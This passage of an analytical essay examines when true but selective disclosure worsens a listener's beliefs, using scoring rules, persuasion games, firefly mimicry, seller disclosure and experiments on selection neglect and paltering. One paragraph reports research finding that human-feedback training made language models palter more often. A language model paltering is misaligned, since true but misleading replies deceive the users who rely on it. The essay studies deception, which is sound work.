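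All of them were thinking about someone deciding whether to gather evidence, and none needed to consider a speaker with an agenda. The result still applies when there is one, because a listener who knows the speaker's policy can treat the speaker as an instrument with known faults, like a thermometer that reads three degrees high.

### What the listener has to get right

The proof requires the right prior, the right idea of the policy and the right way of updating.

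Suppose the judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty when only 5% are. The same investigation still moves her probability of guilt to 0.5 or 0, but her average Brier loss now rises from 0.110 to 0.114. She would still expect the investigation to help her, because the proof that it helps uses her own probabilities, which are wrong here.

She must also be right about the policy, which Nora got wrong. In the courtroom, the judge knows the policy because the prosecutor commits to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend commitment as a fair approximation in some real settings. For example, American prosecutors have to hand over material evidence that favours the accused, and drug companies must submit the design of a trial before they run it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the outcome is the same if the speaker may withhold a result, as long as the listener can verify what he reports and knows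 which tests he ran. A judge who knows about a test but isn't told its result will suspect the worst.

The proof itself doesn't need commitment. It is enough that the listener has worked out correctly what the speaker does, as players do in an equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their strategy alone. (Sobel does find deception in equilibrium, but he uses a different baseline.)

Correct updating takes more than crossing out the possibilities a message rules out. An example from Pettigrew shows this when retold with a speaker. The numbers 1 to 4 stand in a circle, and each is equally likely to be the winner. The speaker truthfully tells you that the winner is one of three numbers, always naming the winner and its two neighbours. If the winner is 2, you hear "1, 2 or 3". You cross out 4 and give the others a third each, so you now think the winner is probably odd, but it is even.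 Whichever number wins, the message misleads you in the same way, and your Brier loss on odd or even rises from 0.25 to 0.44, although everything you heard was true. Pettigrew adds a bet in which you gain 4 if you are right about odd or even and lose 6 if you are wrong. You would have turned it down before the message, but afterwards you accept it and always lose.

The listener's mistake was to update on what the speaker said without considering when he would have said it. He says "1, 2 or 3" only if the winner is 2, so a listener who updates on the fact that he said it knows the winner is 2. Pettigrew reports a general result, due to Peter Brown and Miriam Schoenfield, that people who update on the fact that they received a piece of evidence never expect to end up worse off for doing so, however the evidence reaches them. The listener in the proof has to do this with everything she hears,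 including silences, which is a lot to ask of a real person.

The listener must also have exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem fails for people whose beliefs are imprecise, such as someone who puts the chance of flooding somewhere between 20% and 50%. The paper covers decisions, not scores, but imprecise beliefs are common enough for the result to matter.

### On average and in one case

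If a listener meets all these conditions, the harm score averaged over a policy is never positive, however manipulative the policy looks. Scoring single cases instead, such as the innocent defendant with the incriminating report, gives positive scores far too often, as it did for the honest neighbour. With two states, any message that changes the listener's belief without settling the question leaves some probability on both, so the speaker must sometimes send it in each. The message also makes the listener less confident in one of the states, so it does harm when that state is the true one, even if the speaker is an honest weather forecaster.

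One could also average over all cases with the same true state. An innocent defendant might prefer this, since it measures how the investigation affects beliefs about people like him. For innocent defendants as a group, the judge's Brier loss rises from 0.09 to (3/7) × 0.25, or about 0.107. The average harm is +0.017, so the investigation makes her beliefs about innocent people slightly worse on average, and only the improvement in her beliefs about the guilty makes up for it.

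With log loss, this finding disappears. The average harm for innocent defendants is −0.06, and for a listener who meets the conditions it can't be positive in any state. By Bayes' rule, the harm of one message in log loss is

harm(m, s) = ln [P(m) / P(m | s)]

and the average of this over the messages the speaker sends in state s is minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Roughly speaking, each state tends to produce the messages that point towards it. They point towards it enough to lower the average log loss, though not always enough to lower the average Brier loss.

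The prosecutor does not seem to deceive the judge, since she knows what he did and why, and she has drawn the right conclusion from it. He can be faulted for choosing a blunt investigation when a sharp one was available, because 30 innocent people were convicted as a result. Comparing the judge's beliefs with what she believed beforehand can't reveal this fault. Cheng and You (2025), who have language models play games of this kind in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also describe such influence as stopping short of deception.

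### The firefly that fakes a mating signal

A harder case is the fireflies that copy another species' mating flash and eat the males who answer it. This is deception if anything in nature is, but does it still count if the males have had time to adapt?

In the online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Davis gives numbers for the case. A male explores a new patch of forest, which holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes him certain of a mate. Then a mutant predator starts to flash as well. When a male sees her flash, his Brier loss, summed over the three states, rises from 1.06 to 2, so the harm is +0.94. Under log loss the harm is infinite, because the flash led him to assign the predator zero probability.

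Over many generations the mutation spreads, and the males' responses adjust to predators that always flash. After a flash, a male now assigns probability 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator. If the flash came from a predator, the male gets eaten, but the flash has doubled the probability he assigns to the truth. The harm is −0.17 in Brier loss and −0.69 in log loss, so by both measures the predator has improved his beliefs.

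Fallis and Lewis accept this conclusion. They compare the flash to a game in which a ball is hidden under one of three cups. If you turn over the third cup and find it empty, your probabilities for the other two rise from a third to a half each. One of those two cups is also empty, so your probability for a false state has risen, but nobody would say that you had been misled. At equilibrium the flash works the same way, since it only rules out an empty patch of forest. They agree that the flash was misleading when the mimicry first began, but they think it is now merely sneaky.

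Their verdict depends on the numbers more than they acknowledge. They ask how eliminating a false state could ever take anyone further from the truth. Pettigrew's weather example shows how, and its probabilities also suit the fireflies. Suppose the chances are 40% for a mate, 10% for a predator and 50% for nothing. The flash changes these to 80%, 20% and zero. If a predator sent it, the male's Brier loss rises from 1.22 to 1.28, because most of the probability taken from "nothing" goes to "mate". The rarer predators are, the larger the increase. With log loss, the flash never does harm at equilibrium, because log loss depends only on the probability of the truth, which the flash always raises.

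A commenter on Davis's essay raises what seems a better objection. The male acts on more than his probability of a predator. He flies towards the flash because he thinks there may be a mate, and the flash has raised his probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3 when there is none. If we score only his beliefs about whether the patch holds a mate, his Brier loss rises from 0.11 to 0.44, and his log loss also rises. The same flash at the same equilibrium therefore makes his beliefs worse on this two-state score, although it improves them when all three states are scored. Anyone scoring the flash has to choose the list of states first, and that choice can change whether the flash counts as deceptive.

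The average over the whole policy is never positive, whichever list we use. By this measure, mimicry can even benefit the male. If predators stayed dark, a flash would always mean a mate, but a dark patch could hold either a predator or nothing, and his expected Brier loss over the three states would be 0.25. With mimicry, a dark patch is always empty and only the flashes are doubtful, so his expected loss is 0.22. He is better informed on average, but he has lost certainty about the flashes, which he has every reason to follow, and gained it about dark patches, which he had no reason to visit.

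### Bringing meaning back in

Davis doubts that deception vanishes once the victims have learned to allow for the lie. There must be some reason why we call the flash a mating signal that predators abuse, rather than a signal that means "mate or predator". Davis borrows an explanation from Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who take a signal's meaning from the part of the game in which speaker and listener want the same thing. Males and their mates both gain if the male finds the female, so the flash means "mate", and a predator who sends it is sending something false. On this view a lie depends on honest use, because if deceivers took over completely, the signal would no longer carry any information for them to abuse.

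Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, had proposed something similar. He determines a signal's content by the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which different states get different signals. Fallis and Lewis have since changed their view. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), they still hold that the male learns a truth, that he is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. But they now offer an account of what signals mean on which mimicry misleads him, and they count it as deception.

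Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, think that games of this sort are poorly suited to studying deception, because the players usually have payoffs and strategies but no representation of the world that could be false. On their account, the predator's flash is deceptive because its function is to put the male in the same state of mind as a real mate would, when that state is false. This lets them distinguish the firefly from the monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look alike and both taste unpleasant. The resemblance keeps a bird from telling which butterfly it sees, but its function isn't to make the bird believe anything false.

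These replies all give the natural verdict on the firefly, but they rely on a standard of what the message means or what it is for, which the harm score was supposed to do without. One could build such a standard into the score by replacing the reference listener, a male who has adapted, with one who takes every flash to mean "mate". The predator's flash would then score +0.94 no matter how well the real males had adapted. But the score would no longer describe the beliefs of any actual firefly, and it would find the same kind of harm in a glowing letter of recommendation that every reader discounts.

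In the courtroom it isn't even obvious what the standard meaning of a report would be. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the prosecutor's choice of investigation gives the reports their meaning, so he has no earlier, honest usage to abuse. Skyrms and Barrett's approach does yield an answer, because the prosecutor and the judge want the same verdict when the defendant is guilty. An incriminating report would then mean "guilty", and half of those reports would be false. A judge who took them to mean "guilty" would suffer an average harm of +0.09, but the judge who knows the policy doesn't take them that way, and her average harm is −0.06.

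## When does true but selective disclosure make beliefs worse?

If a listener starts with the right prior and knows the disclosure policy, true statements can't make their beliefs worse on average, however the speaker selects them. So people whose beliefs do get worse on average must be mistaken about something. Often they misunderstand the policy and so misjudge what the speaker has left out. But a well-known argument in economics implies that speakers shouldn't be able to mislead people by leaving things out.

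### Why silence should give a seller away

Suppose houses come in grades from 1 (very damp) to 5 (completely dry), all equally common. Sellers can prove their house's grade for free or say nothing, but they can't lie. Buyers pay a price equal to the grade they expect, so they pay 3 for a house that could be any grade.

If every seller kept quiet, the owners of 4s and 5s would do better by proving their grade. Once they do, the houses with silent sellers are all 1s, 2s and 3s and fetch only 2, so the owners of 3s prove their grade too. That lowers the price of the remaining houses to 1.5, which gives the owners of 2s a reason to do the same. Only the owners of 1s stay silent, so buyers know that a silent seller has a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

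Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published the argument in 1981. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman earns more commission the more a buyer orders. He can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about the product, and he can be as vague as he likes, as long as what he says is true. (Sobel calls a vague but accurate statement true but not the whole truth.) The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman hides things only when they are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Luca could treat Sam the same way by asking about January and assuming the worst unless Sam proves otherwise.

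Milgrom's result holds only if reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when information is missing. Milgrom also describes a version of the game in which the salesman reports his most favourable data and withholds the rest.

### What keeps bad news hidden

Unravelling stops if buyers can't be sure that a seller has anything to hide. Suppose 40% of houses flood, the rest stay dry, and half the owners in each group have had an inspection. Owners with a clean report show it. Out of 100 houses, 30 then have a clean report on display, and the owners of the other 70 show no report. Of those 70 houses, 40 flood, so a buyer who reasons correctly puts the risk for each at 57%. Showing a bad report would raise that to 100%, so owners with bad reports withhold them, and buyers can't tell them apart from owners who never had an inspection.

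Owners may also stay silent because proof costs too much. If a certificate in the example with five grades costs 0.8, the owners of 3s, 4s and 5s still buy one. The owner of a 2 would net 1.2 with a certificate but gets 1.5 without one, because buyers pay silent owners the average of the 1s and 2s. Some bad news therefore stays hidden, though buyers know roughly how bad it is.

Neither of these obstacles involves a mistake by the buyers, so neither can make their beliefs worse on average. But many people don't ask why a seller said nothing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations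 were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

Receivers like these remove the pressure on sellers to disclose. If buyers value every house at 3 when its seller says nothing, sellers of houses worth 1 or 2 gain by staying silent, and buyers overpay for those houses by 1.5 on average. But these buyers already valued the houses at 3 before the sellers stayed silent, so it isn't obvious that the silence harmed them.

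### Weighing the misreading against the information

To answer this, we need the average harm for a listener who may misread the speaker. As in the courtroom proof, p is the listener's correct prior, q(m) is the correct belief after message m, and S(x, y) is the penalty that someone with belief y expects for stating x. The new term, b(m), is the listener's actual belief after the message. She applies Bayes' rule with a wrong assumption about how the speaker selected the evidence, so b(m) can differ from q(m).

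When the speaker sends m, her average loss is S(b(m), q(m)), compared with S(p, q(m)) if she had kept her prior. The average harm is therefore

average harm = Σ P(m) × [S(b(m), q(m)) − S(p, q(m))]

Now subtract S(q(m), q(m)), the loss of somebody who reads the message correctly, from both terms in the brackets. The total doesn't change, but it separates into two parts:

misreading cost = Σ P(m) × [S(b(m), q(m)) − S(q(m), q(m))]

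information = Σ P(m) × [S(p, q(m)) − S(q(m), q(m))]

average harm = misreading cost − information

Under a proper scoring rule, neither the information gain nor the misreading loss can be negative. The information gain is how much a listener who knew the disclosure policy would have improved, and the misreading loss is how much worse the actual listener does by not knowing it. Selective disclosure makes beliefs worse on average exactly when the misreading loss is larger than the information gain.

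With the Brier loss and two states, this becomes

average harm = Σ P(m) × (b(m) − q(m))² − Σ P(m) × (q(m) − p)²

With log loss, it becomes

average harm = Σ P(m) × D(q(m) ‖ b(m)) − I(state; message)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the listener's belief from the right one, and I is the mutual information, the standard measure of how much a message reduces uncertainty about the state.

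We can check this with Nora, who trusted sellers too much. Her loss from misreading the messages was 0.018, and the information in them was worth 0.09 to someone who read them correctly, so her average harm was −0.072, meaning that her beliefs improved on average despite the misreading. When every seller cited the August inspection, the loss from misreading was 0.09 and the messages carried no information, which gives the harm of +0.09 found earlier. The loss from misreading equals the calibration part of the total loss if no two messages leave the listener with the same belief.

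The derivation doesn't assume that the listener applied Bayes' rule, so the identity also holds for people who reach b(m) in some other way. It does assume that the listener starts from the right prior. If the listener starts from a wrong prior π, one must also subtract S(π, p) − S(p, p), because a message can improve an inaccurate belief more than an accurate one.

Buyers who ignore silence still hold the belief p after it, so for that message the misreading cost and the information are equal and the harm is zero. They have missed a chance to learn something, but they know no less than they did. Buyers who become a little suspicious, but not suspicious enough, gain from the silence because their belief moves part of the way towards the right one. The receivers who weren't sceptical enough in the experiment by Jin and colleagues may well belong in this group. If they do, their reaction to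 silence would show no average harm on a score that uses the prior as its baseline.

A message harms a listener on average only if the listener reads too much into it or reads it the wrong way round. Under the Brier loss with two states, if the message justifies moving the belief by some amount, the listener gains on average from any move in the right direction of less than twice that amount and loses from any larger one. For example, a listener who should move from 50% to 60% still gains on average by moving to 69%, but loses by moving to 71%.

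### One pass out of five tests

A product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one passes a test with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4. The seller runs the test five times, shows the buyer one pass if there is any, and otherwise says nothing. If the buyer sees a pass, he assumes the test was run only once. If he hears nothing, he assumes it was never run and still believes the product is good with probability 0.5.

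If the product had been tested only once, a pass would justify a belief of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67, that it is good, and that is what he believes. But almost every product passes at least once in five attempts. The probability is 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997 for a good product and 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.9222 for a bad one, so his belief should be 0.9997 / (0.9997 + 0.9222), or 0.52. Learning of the pass should have raised his belief by two percentage points instead of seventeen.

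The seller finds a pass to show in 96.1% of cases and says nothing in the other 3.9%. When the seller is silent, the right belief is only 0.004, because a good product hardly ever fails five times in a row. The two parts are then

misreading cost = 0.961 × (0.667 − 0.520)² + 0.039 × (0.5 − 0.004)² = 0.030

information = 0.961 × (0.520 − 0.5)² + 0.039 × (0.004 − 0.5)² = 0.010

so the buyer's expected Brier loss rises from 0.250 to about 0.270. The log loss rises too, from 0.693 to 0.736, with a divergence of 0.070 and mutual information of 0.027.

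Nearly all the information the seller's policy conveys is in the seller's silence, which this buyer ignores. If the buyer saw all five results and interpreted them correctly, his expected Brier loss would fall by 0.133, to about 0.117. Even a buyer who understands the policy gets less than 10% of that improvement.

How many tests does the seller need to run before the policy does harm?

| Tests run | Bad products with a pass to show | Right belief after a pass | Misreading cost | Information | Average harm |
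|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.67 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | −0.0167 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.60 | 0.0356 | 0.0400 | −0.0044 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.56 | 0.0345 | 0.0272 | +0.0073 |
| 4 | 87% | 0.53 | 0.0320 | 0.0167 | +0.0153 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.52 | 0.0302 | 0.0100 | +0.0202 |

Harm first appears when there are three tests, under both log loss and Brier loss. With one test, the buyer reads a pass correctly, and his loss from misreading comes entirely from ignoring the silence of a seller who hides a failure. As the number of tests grows, harm approaches 0.028. In that limit, every seller has a pass to show, so a pass carries no information, but every buyer still moves his belief to 0.67.

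The harm from misreading falls slightly after the second test, but the total harm keeps growing because the harm from lost information rises by more than that. Someone who measured only the misreading would conclude that five tests are better for buyers than two.

A modest rule requiring the seller to always show one result would help this buyer. If no test passed, the seller would have to show a failure. The buyer would again assume that this was the only test, and would lower his belief to 0.25. That is still too optimistic, but the change is in the right direction. With five tests, the rule reduces the harm from 0.020 to 0.013, and the harm begins with the fourth test instead of the third.

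### What people do with evidence they can't see

The buyer in this example doesn't know how the seller picked the result, and telling him might not help. In an experiment in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants knew the selection rule exactly, and many still ignored it.

Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them more of the numbers, favouring those on the same side of 100 as their guess. If they had guessed "above", it showed every remaining number above 100 and added lower ones only if needed to reach a minimum of three. They then gave their estimate and earned up to €18, less a penalty that grew with the square of the error. Before starting, everyone had to answer questions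 that tested whether they understood the rule.

In one task, participants estimated the average of six numbers. The first was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110 but left out 50 and 90. Somebody who had guessed "above" could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100, and so about 70 each on average. Including them gives an estimate of 110, which happened to be exactly right, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The 74 participants in this version answered 119 on average. A control group of 38, who saw the same numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, answered 110 on average.

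Enke rates each answer on a scale from 0, for correct inference, to 1, for averaging the visible numbers and ignoring the rest. Selection raised the rating by between 0.4 and 0.6. But among participants who followed a stable rule, 87% either reasoned correctly or ignored the missing numbers altogether, so few were consistently in the middle.

This split matters for the harm score because the Brier loss squares the error. In the example of the seller with five tests, if half the buyers understand the policy and half take the pass at face value, the average harm is +0.005. If every buyer's belief is instead halfway between those of the two groups, the average belief is the same but the average harm is −0.002. Researchers therefore need each person's belief, because putting a group's average belief into the formula can give the wrong sign.

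The participants who forgot the missing numbers would often have done better with no evidence. Over Enke's eight tasks, always answering 100, the expected average before any draw, would have given a mean squared error of 125. Averaging the visible numbers gives 249, and correct inference gives about 17. These figures depend on the numbers in the eight tasks.

Many participants seem to have made this mistake because they never thought of the missing numbers. To test whether correcting for selection was too hard, Enke ran a version without selection, in which people saw four of eight numbers, chosen at random, and only had to count each missing one as 100. They ignored the missing numbers about as often as before. Harder arithmetic also made the neglect worse, even when the missing number was just as easy to work out. An on-screen reminder to pay attention to the unseen numbers cut the neglect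 by about half.

Feedback on six earlier tasks made no difference in Enke's experiment. Jin and colleagues, however, found too little scepticism specifically when people lacked repeated feedback. The games differ in many ways, and a participant who sees that the true average was 110 doesn't necessarily learn why the answer 130 was wrong.

The reminder's effect is awkward for anyone who wants the harm score to describe the speaker, because the same policy can be harmful or helpful depending on whether a line of text prompts the listener to think about what is missing. In the example with five tests, a reminder that stopped every buyer from taking the pass at face value would change the average harm from +0.020 to −0.010, even if the seller did nothing differently.

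### True answers that mislead

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studied people facing someone who, unlike the computer in Enke's experiment, was trying to mislead them. In a face-to-face negotiation, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land. The buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers, played the head of a firm that built homes but planned a commercial development on this site, which would make the land worth much more. The instructions prompted each student to ask about commercial development.

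Some buyers told the truth. Others lied and said they would build homes. The rest paltered, with lines such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Afterwards the students said what they thought the buyer would do with the land and named the lowest price they would accept:

| Buyer's answer | Students who expected commercial development | Average lowest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|
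| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The palter and the lie did not differ significantly in either respect. Under the experiment's rules for the final price and the bonus, a student who named the average figure after a palter earned about $1.80 less than one who named the average figure after the truth.

The experiment can't show how much harm the palter did compared with the students' beliefs before they asked, because Rogers and colleagues did not measure those beliefs and had no group whose buyer dodged the question. The students already knew that the buyer's firm built homes. If only 8% of them expected commercial development before asking, the palter changed nothing and the truthful answer accounts for the whole difference.

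Every buyer in the experiment also secretly planned to build something commercial. In real life, many firms that have only ever built homes presumably intend to build more of them, and the same answer from those firms would push an owner towards the truth. Suppose the answer lowers an owner's probability of commercial development from 50% to 8%. By the Brier loss, it does harm on average only if more than 29% of the buyers who give it are planning something commercial, since 29% is halfway between the two probabilities. The experiment gives good reason to worry about palters because it measures their effect on the people they mislead, but the average harm also depends on how many of the owners who hear the answer are misled.

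In another of the paper's studies, a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said they lied outright that often. In an online study, also from the paper, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. Some could either tell the truth or lie, and others could either tell the truth or palter by describing how well the car had started in the cold last week. Lying gave an 80% chance of a one-dollar bonus, paltering 60% and honesty 30%. Although lying gave the best chance of a bonus, only 55% of the people who could lie did so, compared with 71% of those who could palter.

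The survey needs some caution because other researchers have accused one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in different papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, an online record of who handled the data for this paper, three of the four other co-authors say that Gino helped to collect data only for the survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. The negotiation results look unaffected, though they come from a small sample of students.

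Language models also palter. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models on human feedback made their paltering more frequent and more harmful. Another language model labelled the replies, and human raters who tried similar labelling agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Scoring the reader's beliefs would avoid arguments about what counts as a palter, but it would require measuring those beliefs.

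### When picking the best result helps

Even self-serving selective reporting isn't always bad for the listener. In the example with five tests, it was bad because bad products passed so easily. Suppose instead that the test is harder, so that a good product passes with probability 0.4 and a bad one with probability 0.1. The seller again shows a pass if there is one and otherwise stays silent.

A buyer who knows the seller's policy gets information worth 0.030 from one such hard test, measured by Brier loss. If the seller runs two tests and reports the better result, the information is worth 0.052, and with five tests it is worth 0.074. Extra attempts at the hard test mostly give good products another chance to pass, whereas extra attempts at the easy test mostly help bad products pass. Seeing every result would be better still, but with two hard tests this raises the value only from 0.052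 to 0.055.

Even a buyer who assumes the seller ran only one test can gain from selective disclosure. A pass on the hard test raises his belief from 0.5 to 0.8. His average harm is −0.023 if the seller ran one test and −0.030 if the seller ran two and hid any failures. Hiding failures does him no harm on average until the seller runs eight tests. A regulator who limited sellers to one test instead of two would make this buyer slightly worse informed.

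Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, derive a general condition for measurements that consist of a true value plus random error. A researcher takes k measurements and reports the highest to an evaluator who knows k. When k is 1, this is the same as reporting a random measurement. Let F(x) be the probability that the error is below x. As k grows, the report becomes steadily more accurate if and only if −log F is log-concave (its logarithm curves downwards), and steadily less accurate if and only if −log F is log-convex.

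Normal (bell-shaped) errors meet the condition for selection to help. Very large errors are so rare that the highest of several measurements lands in a fairly predictable place. If a single error has a standard deviation of 1, the error in the highest of five has a standard deviation of only 0.67. That error is also 1.16 too high on average, but an evaluator who knows about the selection can subtract this. Exponential errors have a longer upper tail, so selection hurts. The standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.21, and the evaluator can't subtract the extra noise. The Gumbel distribution lies between these cases. With Gumbel errors, selection makes no difference to the evaluator, and the researcher gains nothing from the extra measurements.

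The accuracy of an evaluator's beliefs depends heavily on knowing k, the number of measurements from which the reported one was selected. An evaluator who takes the highest of five normal measurements at face value has a mean squared error of 1.80, compared with 1 for a single random measurement and 0.45 for an evaluator who corrects for the selection. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about k tends to hurt the evaluator, though a selected result can still be better than a random one.

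They also give a reason for an evaluator to allow selection. A researcher who may report the best result has more to gain from collecting data. If the evaluator insists on a random measurement, the researcher makes less effort, so the evaluator can end up better informed by allowing some cherry-picking.

Selection can even improve the decisions of an evaluator who doesn't know about it. If the evaluator is strongly inclined to reject everything, inflated results lead to more acceptances, and the benefit of accepting more good proposals can outweigh the harm of accepting more bad ones. This can happen even if the evaluator's beliefs don't improve. In the example with the easy test, a seller who runs three tests does average harm of +0.0073 to the beliefs of a buyer who takes the pass at face value. But if that buyer purchases anything he thinks is more than 55% likely to be good, and 55% is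 his break-even point, he still gains slightly on average. He buys because he believes the probability is 67%, and the correct figure, 56%, is still just high enough to justify buying.

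## Against what comparison should the harm be counted?

Every harm score so far has compared the listener's belief with the one they held before the message. By that measure, a seller who keeps quiet about a damp house does no harm to buyers who infer nothing from silence, even if they overpay. Many people would object that the seller could have told them. To count the silence as harm, we have to compare the buyers' belief with something other than their earlier belief.

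One alternative baseline is the belief that someone who understood the speaker's disclosure policy would reach from the same message. Another is the most accurate belief the speaker could have produced by sending a different message. A third is what the listener would believe if the speaker disclosed everything.

### Five tests, four baselines

In the earlier example, a seller runs five tests and shows one passing result if there is any. A buyer who takes that result at face value has an average Brier loss of 0.270. His loss would have been 0.250 if he had kept his prior, 0.240 if he had understood the seller's policy, and 0.117 if he had seen all five results.

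The baseline that uses a different message requires a list of the messages the seller could have sent. Suppose she can only show a pass or say nothing, and the best message is whichever brings the buyer's belief closer to what the five results justify. Then she should show this buyer a pass only if at least four tests passed, and his average loss would be 0.207.

| Baseline | Seller shows a pass, buyer takes it at face value | Seller shows a pass, buyer knows the policy | Seller never shows anything, buyer stays at 50% |
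|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the message | +0.020 | −0.010 | 0 |
| Correct reader's belief | +0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Best belief from a pass or silence | +0.063 | +0.060 | +0.043 |
| Belief after seeing all five results | +0.153 | +0.123 | +0.133 |

If harm is measured against the buyer's prior, withholding information does no harm, so the silent seller scores zero. If it is measured against full disclosure, she scores +0.133, nearly as much as the +0.153 of the seller who misleads her buyer. Most of the misleading seller's score is also for withholding. Only 0.030 of it comes from the buyer misreading her, and the other 0.123 comes from information that even a buyer who read her policy perfectly would have lacked.

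The gap between the misleading seller and the silent one is 0.020 in three of the four rows. As long as the buyer keeps reading messages the same way, the baselines in those three rows depend on the situation and the buyer, not on what the seller chose to do. Switching between them therefore shifts both sellers' scores equally and never changes which seller comes out worse.

The correct reader's belief, by contrast, changes with the speaker's policy. Using it as the comparison counts only the harm from misreading, so the harm is zero for every listener who reads the speaker correctly, however little the speaker reveals. Some economists define deception in much this way. Sobel cites Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior information and the players' actual strategies. Under that definition, deception is impossible in equilibrium.

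However, this baseline can rank an unhelpful speaker above a helpful one. Misreading the house sellers added 0.018 to the Brier loss of Nora, the trusting buyer, but their remarks still lowered her loss by 0.072. A seller who told her nothing would have scored zero and so would look better than the sellers who helped her. The score also makes little sense for a single message, because a misreading can be lucky. If the basement is dry, Nora's overconfident 10% is more accurate than the correct reader's 25%, and the seller scores −0.05 because she misread the message.

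### How much could the seller have said?

The scores in the third row depend heavily on which messages the seller could have sent. If she could also have shown a single failure, the harm to the buyer who takes results at face value rises from +0.063 to +0.118. If she could have shown any selection of the results, her best choice is all five, so the third and fourth baselines both give +0.153.

But suppose the seller also knows whether the product is good, and we judge her messages by how close they bring the buyer's beliefs to the truth. She could then bring them even closer by showing only the passes of good products and only the failures of bad ones. The harm becomes +0.262, because the best message for a buyer who never suspects selection is itself selective. It seems strange to blame a seller for not cherry-picking results to make the buyer's beliefs more accurate.

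Comparing against full disclosure also sets no clear limit on how much a speaker must say. If the seller knows the quality and can prove it, disclosing everything would bring the buyer's loss to zero. Measured against that, her harm score rises to +0.270, although she has said the same thing as before. The more a speaker knows, the more she has to say to avoid a positive score. A doctor asked about a rash would have to tell the patient everything she has read about skin that might improve the patient's beliefs.

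### Sobel's definition

Sobel builds his account of deception on the comparison with other messages. Write b(m) for the listener's belief after message m. In a given state, m is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another message n such that

b(m) = w × b(n) + (1 − w) × r

Here r is a belief that gives the true state no probability, and w is a weight of at least 0 and less than 1. The belief after m is therefore the belief after n with a completely wrong belief mixed in. Equivalently, if the listener's belief changed from b(n) to b(m), the true state would lose at least as large a share of its probability as any other state. The message n must leave the true state some probability.

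Sobel illustrates this with two states, 0 and 1, and two messages, A and B. The speaker always sends B in state 1, but in state 0 she sometimes sends A and sometimes B. A listener who knows this pattern is certain of the state after A but not after B, so sending B in state 0 is deceptive. It is also a lie if people ordinarily take B to mean "the state is 1".

The sellers Luca deals with behave in the same way, where A is admitting to flooding and B is making the August remark. If Sam had admitted to it, Luca would have been certain that the basement floods. The August remark leaves him only 25% confident that it does, which is a one-to-three mix of certainty that it floods and certainty that it stays dry. By this definition, Sam has deceived him.

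Sobel calls a whole strategy deceptive if it includes a deceptive message in even one state. The sellers' policy is therefore deceptive, although it lowers Luca's average Brier loss by 0.09 and he understands it perfectly.

A speaker can avoid deceiving people even by this strict standard if the number of possible messages is finite. A deceptive message always gives the truth a lower probability than some other message would, so the message that gives the truth the highest probability can't be deceptive. A speaker also can't deceive a listener whose belief would be the same whatever the speaker said. Sobel considers both properties essential to any notion of deception.

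Sobel rejects the prior as a baseline because it can leave a speaker with no message that avoids a positive score. Suppose a buyer's belief that the basement floods drops from 40% to 10% whatever the seller says, even if she tells him that it floods. If it does flood, every possible message scores +0.45. That is a good reason not to blame her, but the buyer's beliefs have still got worse, and a measure of harm to beliefs should count that. Sobel notes that a speaker can be in this position only if the players are out of equilibrium, which is common enough among real listeners.

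The two baselines give the most clearly different results for partial disclosure. The owners who hid a bad inspection report look the same to a buyer as owners who never had an inspection. A buyer who reasons correctly raises his probability of flooding from 40% to 57% when an owner shows no report. If the house floods, his Brier loss is 0.18 lower than it would have been under his prior, but 0.18 higher than if the owner had shown the report. Sobel counts it as deceptive to reveal only part of the truth when the speaker could reveal all of it, even in games where partial disclosure is the only equilibrium. He concedes that his definition may permit "too much" deception.

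### When deception has to do damage

The mixing test does not depend on what a message ordinarily means or on what anyone gains or loses by it. Sobel calls a message damaging if another message would have led the listener to a decision that is better for him in the true state.

Deception can be good for the listener when there are more than two states. Suppose Sam's basement floods, and Luca is choosing whether to pay 5 for insurance that covers a loss of 10 from either flooding or damp. Sam can say nothing, or he can say "it gets a bit damp", which is an attempt to play the problem down:

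| | Floods | Damp | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca's belief if Sam says nothing | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Luca's belief after "a bit damp" | 10% | 60% | 30% |

The remark is deceptive because it cuts Luca's probability of flooding by two thirds and cuts no other state's probability by as much. But if Sam says nothing, Luca expects a loss of 4, doesn't buy the insurance and loses 10 in the flood. After the remark, he expects a loss of 7, buys the insurance and loses only 5.

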